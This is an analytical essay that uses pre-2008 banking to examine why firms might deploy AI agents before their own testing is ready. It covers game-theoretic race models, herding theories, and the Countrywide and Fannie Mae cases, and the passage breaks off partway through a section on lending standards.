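# Competitive pressure and the premature deployment of AI agents: lessons from banks before 2008

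## Why a firm might exceed its own risk limits

Companies often adopt products or technologies because their competitors have. This is usually harmless, and it is a common way for useful ideas to spread through an industry. It becomes a safety problem when a firm judges a risk to be larger than it wants to bear but goes ahead anyway for fear of losing business to less careful rivals.

Banking before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 is the standard example of firms exceeding their own risk limits. US mortgage lenders, including Countrywide, relaxed their lending terms as competitors did, and large banks, including Citigroup, built up holdings of securities whose value depended on such loans. When house prices fell, the losses ruined some of these firms and nearly ruined others. A similar question now arises about whether some companies deploy AI agents before their own tests and controls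 are ready because others are doing so. The answer matters for policy because supervisory limits, disclosure by firms and common standards among competitors address different causes. A remedy that works for a firm afraid of its rivals may do nothing for one that has misread the danger.

### Terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a sequence of actions toward a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent in a bank's service department might read a complaint, look up the account, issue a refund and close the case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly describes agentic systems as taking consequential actions rather than only outputting predictions. The distinction matters for risk because a person can still discard a bad prediction, but a mistaken payment has already left the firm. A *deploying firm*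 is a company that uses an AI system in its own business, whether or not it built the system.

*Risk tolerance* is the amount and kind of risk a firm has decided to accept. Banks also call it "risk appetite", and they often set parts of it as numerical limits, such as a ceiling on one type of loan. The *risk function* is the staff who check the business side's risk-taking and can block it. Banks call this staff the "second line of defence", with the business side as the first. *Model risk management* is the process banks use to test, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. These are all internal to the firm, whereas *supervisory guidance* is a regulator's statement of the practice it expects, and is usually not binding. Whether a firm follows guidance therefore doesn't determine whether it stays within its own risk tolerance.

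*Defensive adoption* means taking up a product or technology mainly to avoid losing ground to rivals who have it. *Herding* means firms making the same choice because others have made it, when their own information or judgment would lead them to choose differently. The two overlap, but a firm can adopt defensively because of a single dangerous competitor, with no herd to follow. A firm can also join a herd without fearing any rival, because it trusts other people's judgment more than its own.

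A heavy loss does not show that a firm exceeded its tolerance, because a firm can lose a great deal on a risk it accepted with open eyes. Three kinds of evidence would show it:

- a breached limit: the firm held more of the risk than its own written policy allowed;
- an overruled risk function: the staff responsible for checking the risk objected, and the business side went ahead;
- a recorded judgment that the risk was too high, made before the outcome by the people who then took it.

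Breaches are harder to identify when a firm changes its limits. A board may raise a limit after its risk staff have examined the product and agreed, which is a change of risk tolerance that any firm is entitled to make. But it may also raise a limit because the business has already exceeded it. The written policy then shows no breach, so a reviewer has to look for an objection that somebody set aside, or for minutes in which the directors still describe the risk as excessive.

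### A race between two firms

Even a well-informed firm can exceed its own risk limit. Suppose two firms are testing AI agents for the same kind of work, and each has a stated limit of 2 on expected failure cost. If both wait until testing is finished, each earns 10. A firm that deploys early while its rival waits takes 5 of the rival's business but bears an expected failure cost of 3 (for example, a one-in-ten chance of an incident costing 30). If both deploy early, neither takes business from the other and both bear the cost of 3. Each cell below shows the firm's earnings first and the rival's second.

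| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **Firm deploys early** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the rival waits, the firm gets 12 by deploying early and 10 by waiting. If the rival deploys early, the firm gets 7 by deploying early too and 5 by waiting. Deploying early is better by 2 in both cases, so the firm doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy early and get 7 each, when they could have had 10 each if both had waited.

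The same result holds for other numbers, as long as the business a firm takes from its rival by deploying early, *s*, is larger than the expected cost of failure, *c*. If the rival waits, the firm gets 10 + *s* − *c* by deploying and 10 by waiting. If the rival deploys, the firm gets 10 − *c* by deploying and 10 − *s* by waiting. Deploying is better by *s* − *c* in both cases. But if both firms deploy, neither gains business from the other and each gets 10 − *c*, which for any positive *c* is less than the 10 each would get if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

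In the example, the risk function is right that 3 is above the limit of 2, and the business side is right that the firm will lose 5 if it keeps to the limit and the rival moves. The firm exceeds the limit because it loses less by doing so than by keeping to it, not because anyone has misjudged the risk.

A promise from the rival to wait does not help, because a firm that believes it still chooses between 12 for deploying and 10 for waiting, and it deploys. The payoffs themselves have to change. A penalty of 2.5 on early deployment would be enough, because deploying alone would then bring 9.5 against 10 for waiting, and deploying alongside the rival would bring 4.5 against 5. A liability rule that raised the firm's own failure cost above 5 would also work, as would anything that made customers slower to switch. Repetition can help too. If the same firms face this choice every year without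 end, and each would respond to one early deployment by deploying early every year afterward, both can keep waiting so long as they value next year's earnings at 40 percent or more of this year's. Repetition also works through payoffs, since a firm that gains by deploying early now would lose later, and it requires that each firm can see what the other has done.

### When failing together costs less

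Now suppose that the business that moves falls from 5 to 2, and that a firm that deploys alone still bears an expected cost of 3, but when both firms deploy and fail together, the cost to each falls to 1.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 10, 10 | 8, 9 |
| **Firm deploys early** | 9, 8 | 9, 9 |

Deploying brings a firm 9 whatever its rival does, while waiting brings 10 if the rival also waits and 8 if the rival deploys. Both waiting and both deploying are therefore stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. A firm does better to deploy once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, and a rumour could be enough to persuade it of that.

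The change also lowers the firm's own estimate of its risk. Risk staff who assume that rivals will deploy calculate an expected cost of 1, comfortably within the limit of 2, though the agent is no safer than before. The remaining cost of 2 may have shifted to customers, taxpayers, or the owners of a firm whose managers escape blame. A limit on the firm's own expected loss will allow such a deployment, while a limit on the agent itself, such as a maximum error rate or a list of tests it must pass, will not.

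These firms may need only assurance from each other. Each prefers to wait if it is confident that the other will, and neither gains from a false promise, because a firm that intends to deploy earns 9 whether or not its rival waits. Assurance is harder to provide among twenty firms, since one doubtful competitor may be enough to make the rest lose confidence. Even then, the problem is one of information and trust, and solving it does not require fines. Assurance would not solve the race in the earlier table.

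Joint failure is a realistic prospect for AI agents. *Correlated agent behaviour* means AI agents at different firms acting alike at the same moment, for example because they run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that the risk from a shared model does not average away however many agents a system contains, though their numerical parameters are illustrative and they leave calibration to real deployments as an open problem. Their result implies that joint failure is more likely, but does not settle whether it costs each firm less than failing alone. If every firm's agents break down in the same hour, there may be nobody left to take over the work, which would raise the cost to each firm.

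The two tables take *s* and *c* as given. Five bodies of theory, nearly all older than the crisis, suggest what determines them. Fear of falling behind and pay tied to relative performance increase what a firm or its managers lose by waiting. Reputation and the prospect of rescue make failure less damaging when other firms fail too. Learning from rivals changes only the firm's estimate of that damage.

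### Learning from what rivals do

An *informational cascade* is a run of identical choices in which each person ignores private evidence and relies on what earlier people chose. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them one after another. Each starts from odds of 51 to 49 in favour of A and has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the initial odds and also chooses A. Since she would have gone there whatever her tip, her choice carries no information, and the third person is in the same position as she was. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that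 B is better.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculate how often people who follow earlier choosers end up making the wrong choice. In their simplest case, an innovation is worth either 1 or 0 with equal odds, adopting it costs one half, and each chooser has a private signal that is right with probability *p*. If the first two choosers both adopt, the third adopts whatever the signal, and a cascade has begun. The chance that no cascade has started after an even number *n* of choosers is (*p* − *p*²) raised to the power *n*/2, which is below 0.1 percent after ten. When signals are right three times in four, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 19 percent of the time.

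Banerjee's model depends on the assumption that people see what others chose but not why. This fits companies fairly well, since they announce in press releases that an agent has gone live but rarely include the test results. The model does not rely on distorted incentives, because each person keeps the whole return on her own choice. A firm in a cascade believes it is within its risk tolerance. Its own pilot may put the expected cost at 3, but it reasons that ten competitors would not have gone ahead unless the true figure were lower, and it revises its estimate to below 2. Its records might show that the risk function was overruled, but not that executives thought the risk was too high.

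One objection to the basic model is that herds disappear once investors can choose how much to invest, rather than only whether to invest, because the amount a firm commits reveals how confident it is. This matters for AI agents because a company can deploy an agent to one percent of its customers, which conveys more than an announcement alone. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, answer that herds return when investors can also choose when to invest. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding Through Booms and Busts*, add that rational herding into a new technology ends badly when the technology is unproductive and the early information about it is too optimistic.

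Two observations would separate a cascade from the other explanations. The first is whether the industry carries on after credible reports of failure. If it does, it is probably not in a cascade, because cascades are fragile. Choices after the first few add no information, so a single public signal can end a long-running cascade even if it is weaker than one firm's private evidence, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show. When signals are right three times in four, ten public disclosures for every thousand choosers raise the share of crowds that end up right from 81 to 98 percent. The second observation is whom firms copy. A firm that wants information should copy anyone likely to be well informed, including companies in other markets, whereas a firm that fears for its business will watch its direct competitors.

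### Managers' careers and pay

The people who make a firm's decisions may have interests that differ from the firm's. Managers may copy one another because they are blamed less for failing together than for failing alone, which is called *reputational herding*. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that a manager concerned about standing in the labour market can rationally mimic other managers and ignore substantial private information, even though the result is inefficient for society. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, none of them know which kind they are, and the market judges them by both their decisions and the outcomes. As Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, the central assumption is that able managers all observe part of the same truth, while the others observe unrelated noise. Two managers who make the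 same decision therefore look able, and if the investment fails, they can blame bad luck that misled them both, an excuse unavailable to a manager who chose differently and failed.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) finds that managers' signals need to be correlated for herding only in the special case where a signal tells a manager nothing about his or her own ability. In other cases, the second manager may herd even when the signals are independent, though correlation strengthens the tendency. Herding still depends on managers seeking a reputation for good judgment while owners seek profit.

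The difference between an owner's decision and a manager's is clear when failures are rare but cause large losses. Suppose that, after one good report and one bad one, a deployment has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 percent chance of losing 2. It loses 0.2 on average, so an owner would decline it, but a manager whose reputation depends on being right would approve it because it will probably work.

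Comparing managers could test this theory. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and suffer less from a bad outcome. It also predicts more herding where experts' information is highly correlated, which helps to distinguish reputational from informational herding. The study tests these predictions on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability, so that the two groups differ mainly in reputation. At a single company, the most useful evidence would be who kept their jobs after earlier failures, and whether that depended on competitors having failed too.

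Pay can have a similar effect even when nobody doubts a manager's ability. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, observed that investment managers earned more when they beat their competitors, both directly and because clients moved money to funds with high returns. Rajan argued that managers therefore had reason to take risks that investors could not see, especially "tail" risks, which usually pay a little extra but on rare occasions lose heavily. They also had reason to keep their visible investments close to those of their peers, to guard against underperforming. These incentives reinforce each other in a boom, because a manager who knows that others carry the same tail risk expects to look no worse than they do when the losses come. As an example of hidden risk, Rajan cited US money market funds that had used risky derivatives to raise returns. When interest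 rates rose quickly in 1994, these funds came close to falling below their supposedly safe value of one dollar a share.

Relative pay changes both games above. In the race, a manager paid only on the difference between the two firms' earnings is as content when both earn 7 as when both earn 10, and fears only the outcome where the firm earns 5 and the rival 12. The game with shared failure changes more, because deploying alone yields 9 against the rival's 8. The firm would do better to wait and earn 10, but its manager prefers being one ahead to being level, and so deploys even when sure that the rival will wait. Assurance between the firms therefore no longer works, and the payoffs that need changing are those in the manager's contract.

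Rajan's argument holds only if managers are compared with their peers over a shorter period than losses take to appear. It was aimed mainly at fund managers, and Rajan noted that bank managers' pay was less tightly tied to returns, though competition had influenced it. Bonus terms offer a way to test the argument. If pay is the cause, managers with well-established reputations should follow the crowd whenever their bonuses depend on it, and managers with much of their own wealth at stake, or with pay deferred for years, should do so less. Owners who run their own firms don't depend on the labour market or a bonus scheme, so if they follow their rivals just as readily, that would count against both the pay and reputation theories.

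### Fear of falling behind

An owner-run firm may still follow other firms if it fears for its position. *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, 1993) attributes the pressure to adopt an innovation to the number of firms that have already adopted it. The pressure is competitive when a firm that stays out risks performing well below average if the innovation succeeds. Firms also face institutional pressure, because staying out risks making them look abnormal to investors, customers and others whose support they need. Only adoption under competitive pressure is defensive in the strict sense.

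Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, model a bandwagon by giving each firm a threshold, the amount of pressure needed to overcome its reluctance to adopt an innovation. Firms with a threshold of zero adopt at once, which raises the pressure on the others, and those with the next lowest thresholds follow. This continues until the pressure is below the lowest threshold among the remaining firms. If five firms will adopt once zero, one, two, three and four others have done so, all five adopt in turn. If the second firm's threshold were two instead of one, only the first would adopt. In Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's simulations, minor differences between groups of firms likewise had major effects on whether a bandwagon started and how far it went.

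They also found that a bandwagon can lead most firms in a group to adopt an innovation even when most of them expect to lose by it. Of the five theories, this one comes closest to describing a firm that knowingly exceeds its risk tolerance. The returns must be ambiguous, because if everyone knew that the innovation would fail, nobody would fear being left behind. A firm adopts the innovation even though it expects a loss, because it cannot rule out that its competitors are about to do very well.

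Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, builds this fear into a model of AI use. Meng's subject is people who let AI do their reasoning for them, but the payoff carries over to companies:

payoff = *y* − *χ* × max(0, *ȳ* − *y*)

Here *y* is a firm's output, *ȳ* is the average output, and *χ* measures how severe the market penalty is for falling below the average. When other firms use more AI, the average rises, and a firm that does not follow faces a larger penalty. In equilibrium, all firms produce the same amount and none incurs the penalty, although the threat of it has driven them to adopt AI. The loss that a firm feared will therefore not appear in its accounts, and an investigator has to look for the motive in planning papers, board minutes or internal messages written at the time.

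A bandwagon can continue after bad news that would end a cascade. In Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's model, reports of unprofitable experience circulate after each adoption, and bandwagons still occur. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast fragile cascades with conformity that rests on payoffs or sanctions, which grows more robust as more people join. Whether a firm keeps a system after bad news is an imperfect test of its motive, since it may also persist because withdrawing the system has become expensive. The test works better when combined with timing. A defensive adopter should move soon after a direct competitor does, name that competitor or its own market share as the reason, and hold back where it has no close rival.

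### Expecting to be rescued together

Unlike most businesses, banks have a reason to prefer failing together to failing alone. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argue in *Too many to fail* that when only a few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator finds it best to bail out some or all of them. A bank that foresees this has an incentive to take the same risks as the others, so that if it fails, they fail too. This incentive is stronger for small banks, whereas the better-known "too big to fail" guarantee mainly concerns large ones.

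But a bank also has a reason to hold different risks from its rivals, because if it survives while a rival fails, it may be able to buy the rival cheaply. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, note that in the Acharya and Yorulmazer model banks seek to fail together only if the rescue is worth more to them than that profit. In Farhi and Tirole's own model, a central bank that cuts interest rates to save troubled banks lowers them for the whole economy, and much of the cost is the same whether few or many banks need saving. The cut is therefore worthwhile only when many banks are in trouble. Banks can expect help only if many of them take risks together, which makes it "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". If they can choose how closely their risks match, they match them as closely as possible, the opposite of what standard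 portfolio theory recommends.

In the game with shared failure, the public now pays the missing 2. This requires that the authorities can neither commit in advance to refusing help nor confine it to those who deserve it. Researchers can test the theory where the prospect of rescue varies. Firms with no such prospect should have no preference for failing together, and credible new limits on bailouts should weaken that preference in the rest. The theory will be hard to extend to firms outside finance that deploy AI agents, because a retailer whose agents fail has no central bank to rescue it. A company could still count on a weaker form of protection, since a regulator may hesitate to ban a practice that an entire industry has adopted or to fine every firm in it. This is an inference from the banking models, and Farhi and Tirole do not make it.

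Farhi and Tirole also connect their argument to a remark by Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, that a bank must keep dancing while the music plays. Fear of falling behind and relative pay would explain the remark about as well as their theory does. Such statements show that a firm was watching its rivals but seldom show why.

### Plain misjudgment

A simpler alternative to all five theories is that firms took too much risk because they underestimated it. On this account, no firm knowingly exceeded its risk tolerance, and competition hardly mattered because firms would have taken the same risks without rivals.

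This account is consistent with similar behaviour across an industry, because firms that use the same information can make the same mistake independently. Two years before the crisis, Rajan gave the example of investors in *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), who relied on agencies' bond ratings. CDOs are securities built from a pool of debts and sold in layers that absorb losses in a set order. Bond ratings could mislead when applied to such highly leveraged instruments, and investors who relied on them would have erred in the same direction. Firms that deploy AI agents and all trust one developer's safety tests would be in a similar position.

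A run of quiet periods can produce the error by itself. In Meng's model, people estimate the chance of failure from the failures they have seen, and each quiet period reduces the estimate by a fixed proportion. The firm that began with a one-in-ten chance of an incident costing 30 has an estimated cost of 3. If the proportion is 10 percent, that estimate falls to 1.97 after four quiet periods, which is under the limit of 2, and to about 1.05 after ten. The agent and the limit have not changed, and the calculation does not include competition. In the full model, the true danger rises in the meantime because people who feel safe come to rely more on AI.

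Misjudgment and competition can also reinforce each other. Farhi and Tirole show that when some banks take on risk because they have misjudged it, better-informed banks become more willing to follow, since banks are more likely to be rescued when many of them have taken the same risk. Mistakes have a similar effect in the race. A rival that deploys early by mistake takes 5 of a careful firm's business, the same as one that does so on purpose, and the careful firm then has to decide whether to hold to its limit. An industry may therefore include both firms that misread the risk and firms that read it correctly and took it anyway.

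Documents written before the outcome was known are usually the best evidence of whether a firm misjudged a risk or knowingly exceeded its limit because of competition. Misjudgment is the better explanation if internal estimates put the risk within the limit, the risk staff agreed, and the firm acted the same way in markets where it had no strong competitor. Competitive pressure is the better explanation if the estimates were above the limit and the firm's stated reason for proceeding was a competitor. Later testimony deserves less weight, because an executive explaining a loss has reason to say that nobody could have seen it coming or that the market left no choice.

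## Mortgage lenders that matched their rivals: Countrywide and Fannie Mae

Senior people at Countrywide and Fannie Mae wrote down what they thought of their rivals and their own risks well before the losses came. Countrywide was the largest US mortgage lender at the height of the housing boom. Fannie Mae bought mortgages from lenders, especially Countrywide, and guaranteed them for investors, rather than lending to home buyers itself. At both companies, someone in authority warned that certain loans were too risky, but the company went on to take more of them.

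### From lender to investor

In 2003, US lenders usually sold home loans soon after making them. The main buyers were Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that the government had chartered to support the mortgage market. They pooled the loans, sold securities that paid investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments (a process called securitisation), and promised to cover any payments that borrowers missed. Fannie and Freddie bought only loans that were below a size limit and met their standards, so lenders that wanted to sell to them had to follow those standards.

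Wall Street banks securitised the loans that Fannie and Freddie could not or would not buy. These "private-label" securities did not carry Fannie and Freddie's guarantee. The banks divided each pool into layers, with the lower layers absorbing the first losses, and rating agencies gave the upper layers their highest grade. Demand for the securities was strong because yields on other highly rated investments were low. Fannie and Freddie's share of all mortgages purchased fell from 57 percent in 2003 to 42 percent in 2004 and 37 percent by 2006, according to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report.

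Much of the private-label business was *subprime* loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit records. Most had a low "teaser" rate for the first two or three years and a much higher rate afterward. Lenders often checked only whether the borrower could afford the teaser rate. When that rate ended, the borrower had to refinance or sell, which was possible as long as house prices kept rising. *Alt-A* loans went to borrowers with better credit but had other risky features, such as requiring little or no proof of income.

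A *pay-option* loan, or option ARM (adjustable-rate mortgage), let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. The smallest permitted payment did not cover the interest, and the lender added the shortfall to the debt. On a $400,000 loan at 7 percent, for example, the first month's interest is $2,333, so a borrower who makes a minimum payment of $1,300 ends the month owing $1,033 more. If the contract caps the debt at 115 percent of the original loan, a borrower who keeps paying the minimum reaches the cap after a little over four years. The monthly payment then rises to about $3,200, enough to repay the debt in full over the remaining term.

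A lender that planned to sell a loan had less reason to care about that jump. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the subprime lender New Century, told the Commission that the definition of a good loan had changed from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold". Selling a loan reduced the amount the lender expected to lose if it failed, and in the two-firm example a smaller expected loss makes an early move more attractive. Lenders still carried some of the risk, because investors could demand that they buy back bad loans, and Countrywide kept many of its pay-option loans.

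### Countrywide's matching strategy

In 2004 Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's co-founder and chief executive, announced a goal of "market dominance". At the time, the company made about 12 percent of US mortgages, and Mozilo wanted it to make 30 percent. The company's efforts to reach that share became the subject of a lawsuit in June 2009, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, charged Mozilo, former president David Sambol and former chief financial officer Eric Sieracki with misleading investors.

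The SEC (2009) alleged that Countrywide followed a "supermarket" strategy, widening its underwriting guidelines (its rules on who could borrow and on what terms) to match any product a competitor offered. For example, if Countrywide required a credit score of 600 for some loan and a rival accepted 560, Countrywide would lower its minimum to 560. If that rival later returned to stricter terms, Countrywide's minimum would stay at 560 as long as another competitor still accepted that score.

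This gave Countrywide a wider range of risky loans than any one rival had. One competitor might accept poor credit but require a large down payment, while another might ask for no down payment but lend only to people with good credit. A lender that matched both would hold both kinds of risk. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives* (2009) that Countrywide matched even lenders that dealt mainly in subprime loans, including when the loan fell outside its own guidelines at the time. He also quoted a warning from the company's chief credit risk officer that the strategy had left Countrywide with a "composite of the riskiest products" offered by any of its rivals.

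Countrywide also approved individual loans as exceptions to its guidelines. The SEC alleged that by the end of 2006 the guidelines were as wide as they had ever been and the number of exceptions was still growing, even though exception loans defaulted more often. Sambol later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that, as long as a loan did the company no financial or reputational harm, Countrywide was "a seller of securities to Wall Street". An exception loan could seem to meet that condition if a buyer was willing to take it.

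Countrywide kept widening its guidelines, so breaches were also hard to find. At the end of 2006, it was making many loans that followed its written policy but that it would have refused three years earlier.

By Countrywide's own figures, loans that met Fannie and Freddie's requirements fell from more than half of its lending in 2003 to less than two-fifths in 2004 and about a third in 2005 and 2006. Loans it labelled subprime rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to about 11 percent in 2004, then fell to around 9 percent. Most of the shift was therefore into loans that Countrywide called prime, including pay-option loans. Khuzami noted that a reader of its filings would have thought close to 80 percent of its 2006 mortgages were prime. In July 2004 Countrywide also relaxed the terms of its pay-option loans, raising the most it would lend from 80 to 90 percent of a home's value. The pay-option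 loans on its own books grew from $5 billion in 2004 to $26 billion in 2005 and $33 billion in 2006.

### What Countrywide's executives wrote

John McMurray, Countrywide's chief risk officer, objected several times. In 2005 he warned Sambol by email that, because Countrywide wanted the widest product line in the industry, it was "clearly out on the 'frontier' in many areas". In a February 2007 email about matching rivals, he doubted that regulators, investors or rating agencies would like the approach, and wrote that Countrywide might seem to some of them to have "ceded our risk standards and balance sheet to whoever has the most liberal guidelines". In *Countrywide exec warned about mortgage risks*, the International Business Times reported both emails from the SEC's complaint. Khuzami said that Sambol and Sieracki also rejected McMurray's requests to warn investors about the looser guidelines.

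Mozilo's emails are harder to reconcile with what the company did. He described loans that financed the entire price of a home as "toxic" and "the most dangerous product in existence". He wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind" on pay-option loans and repeatedly urged it to sell all those it held. Mozilo told an investors' conference that the pay-option loan was a "sound investment". The next day, he sent Sambol an email listing the loan's problems: there was evidence that borrowers were lying on their applications, balances would hit the cap sooner than expected, and many borrowers could not meet the higher payments.

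Mozilo was also willing to give up some business. In emails to senior managers in 2004 and 2005, he warned that pay-option loans could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe" and insisted that Countrywide should not market them to property speculators, who "should go to Chase or Wells not us". He wanted the company's bank to grow more slowly if it could not find enough good loans. The bank did not slow down, and these loans continued to pile up. Managers could not easily follow his instructions and also meet the 30 percent target he had publicly set.

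If the SEC's account is accurate, Countrywide's executives wrote that the risk was too high and overrode the risk function's objections. Lending outside the written guidelines to match a competitor would also have been a breach until the guidelines changed. McMurray and Mozilo wrote these emails before the losses came, but the SEC chose which ones to quote. It aimed to prove that the executives had deceived investors, which did not require showing why they had lent so freely.

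The defendants denied wrongdoing. Mozilo's lawyer called the charges "baseless" and said the market knew and understood Countrywide's risks, as National Mortgage News reported in *SEC Accuses Mozilo of Fraud, Insider Trading*. Sambol's lawyer argued that the SEC was wrong to demand fuller disclosure of lending criteria. Sieracki's lawyer said the former finance chief had believed the company's statements and lost millions on its shares, according to the International Business Times' *Countrywide's Mozilo charged with fraud*. These replies mostly concern what investors knew. If the market did understand the risks, the fraud case would be weaker, but that would not change what McMurray and Mozilo had written about those risks.

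In October 2010 the SEC announced that the three men had settled before trial, neither admitting nor denying the allegations. Mozilo agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty, give up $45 million in gains, and never again serve as an officer or director of a public company. Sambol gave up $5 million, paid a $520,000 penalty and accepted a three-year ban from such roles. Sieracki paid $130,000.

### Fannie Mae's choice in 2005

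Fannie Mae would not buy Countrywide's looser loans, so the share of Countrywide's loans sold to Fannie fell from 72 percent in 2003 to 45 percent in 2004 and 32 percent in 2005, according to *All In*, a later chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. Daniel Mudd, Fannie's chief executive at the time, told staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that customers wanted products designed to "go away from Fannie Mae or around Fannie Mae", and that the company debated whether to take part.

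The debate reached its critical point on June 27, 2005, at a strategy meeting of Fannie's senior officers. Thomas Lund, who ran the single-family mortgage business, told them that risk in the market had "accelerated dramatically". Alternative mortgages were spreading, borrowers were taking on more debt, and lenders were combining risky features. Fannie could either "stay the course" or "meet the market where the market is". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's exhibits include the slides for a Fannie presentation of the same date, "Facing Strategic Crossroads".

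If Fannie Mae stayed the course, it would keep its credit discipline, protect the quality of its loans and preserve its capital, but it would lose volume, revenue, market share and earnings, and weaken its ties to important customers. Meeting the market would mean entering a business in which it had little experience. Lund noted that the company lacked the systems to structure the riskier securities that Wall Street sold, did not know the new credit risks well, and might not earn enough to cover them. Regulators also had concerns about some of the products.

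Fannie's decision depended partly on how long the new market would last. Its former chief business officer testified that executives had asked whether the changes were temporary or permanent (Levin 2010). If they were temporary, Fannie could wait for its customers to come back, but if they were permanent, each year of waiting would cost it more. Lund recommended studying the question while spending heavily to be able to compete in any kind of market. In July, Citibank executives told the board that Fannie could not stay on its current course and proposed that it guarantee subprime and Alt-A loans. Citibank was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie and stood to gain if Fannie agreed.

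According to Lund, the board accepted the cautious recommendation to stay the course for the time being while Fannie built the capacity to compete. But internal reports show that by September 2005 the company had already begun to buy more of the riskier loans, and that by the end of the year it held more Alt-A loans, interest-only loans and loans without full documentation than a year before. In January 2006 Robert Levin proposed to "increase our penetration into subprime", and the board agreed the next month.

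Fannie's guarantee fees show how competition affected its estimates of risk. Its models calculated how much it had to charge lenders for its guarantee to cover likely losses, but it often charged less than that for Alt-A loans. Mark Winer, who was responsible for the models, objected, and recalled that Levin replied: "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?" This resembles the reasoning in Banerjee's restaurant example, where people disregard their own evidence because others have chosen differently. Mudd had a more technical reason to distrust the models, since many of these loans had little history from which to estimate losses. Todd Hempstead, who managed Fannie's western region, said that the company had undercharged to gain market share. These explanations can all be true, because it is easier to overrule an unreliable model when following it would mean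 losing business.

The risk department had little power to resist. When Fannie's chairman, Stephen Ashley, introduced a new chief risk officer, Enrico Dallavecchia, in the summer of 2006, he assured senior staff that Dallavecchia was not there "to be a business dampener". A year later, management told the board that the risk department had everything it needed to support a plan to take on more credit risk. Dallavecchia, whose budget faced a cut, had already told another executive that Fannie had one of the weakest control processes he had seen in his career, and he then wrote angrily to Mudd. He later told the inquiry that he had been tired and upset and that the email to Mudd was more extreme than his actual view, so the budget cut is better evidence of the department's weakness than the tone of his email.

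Fannie lost $2.1 billion in 2007 and $58.7 billion in 2008. The government took control of it in September 2008. That month, its regulator wrote that Fannie's market-share targets had led to strategies for buying riskier products and had put its business goals in conflict with prudent management.

Freddie Mac had faced a similar choice, with Fannie as the competitor. *NINA Mortgages*, an internal Freddie Mac memo, discusses loans made without proof of the borrower's income or assets. It estimates that the company's Alt-A deals, which could collapse without these loans, were worth between $25 million and $75 million for the year, a small sum for a company that earned billions. It also warns that withdrawing would hurt relations with key customers and widen the gap with Fannie, which bought the loans too. As in the two-firm example, being cautious would mean losing some business to a less cautious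 rival.

### Housing goals and government backing

Some of the pressure on Fannie Mae came from the government. The Department of Housing and Urban Development set goals for the share of its purchases that had to serve neglected areas and people with low or moderate incomes. The main goal rose from 50 percent to 52 percent in 2005 and to 56 percent by 2008. Mudd said that the company's ordinary business would meet a goal below 50 percent, but higher goals forced it to seek out qualifying loans.

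Peter Wallison, a member of the inquiry who dissented from its report, thought that government housing policy was the main cause of the crisis. He argued that the policy created competition for borrowers that lowered underwriting standards, and that it led to far more weak loans than the market would have produced alone.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission majority found that the goals had played a smaller part. Its staff asked dozens of current and former Fannie employees and regulators, and all but two said the goals were not the main reason for the riskier purchases. The former executives' testimony is more persuasive because they might have preferred to blame a government mandate for their losses. The types of loan Fannie bought also support this finding. Alt-A loans often went to people with higher incomes, and loans without a stated income could not count toward the goals, so Fannie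 had to buy more qualifying loans to offset them. The law also allowed the company to miss a goal that was infeasible or threatened its soundness, and the department later let it miss two without penalty.

The goals had a more visible influence at Freddie Mac. Richard Syron, its chief executive, fired the chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, partly because Andrukonis worried about relaxing standards to meet the company's mission goals. Syron later conceded that Andrukonis had foreseen the market better than many others. A firm may therefore take more risk than its risk staff advise under pressure from the government as well as from rivals, and the two pressures may be impossible to separate in a single decision.

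Investors treated Fannie's debt as almost as safe as the Treasury's because they expected the government to stand behind it. Fannie could therefore borrow cheaply even as it took on more risk, when an ordinary company might have faced higher interest rates. Its shareholders also stood to keep the profits, while taxpayers would cover much of any very large loss. Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument about banks that fail together fits Fannie poorly, since it could expect help even if it failed alone.

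### Whether competition loosened lending more widely

We can't tell from two prominent firms how lenders in general responded to competition. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Laeven and Igan (2008) tested this more broadly by comparing local mortgage markets across the United States. Their data covered more than 50 million mortgage applications and came from records that federal law requires most lenders to file. Lenders must report every application, including whether they turned it down.

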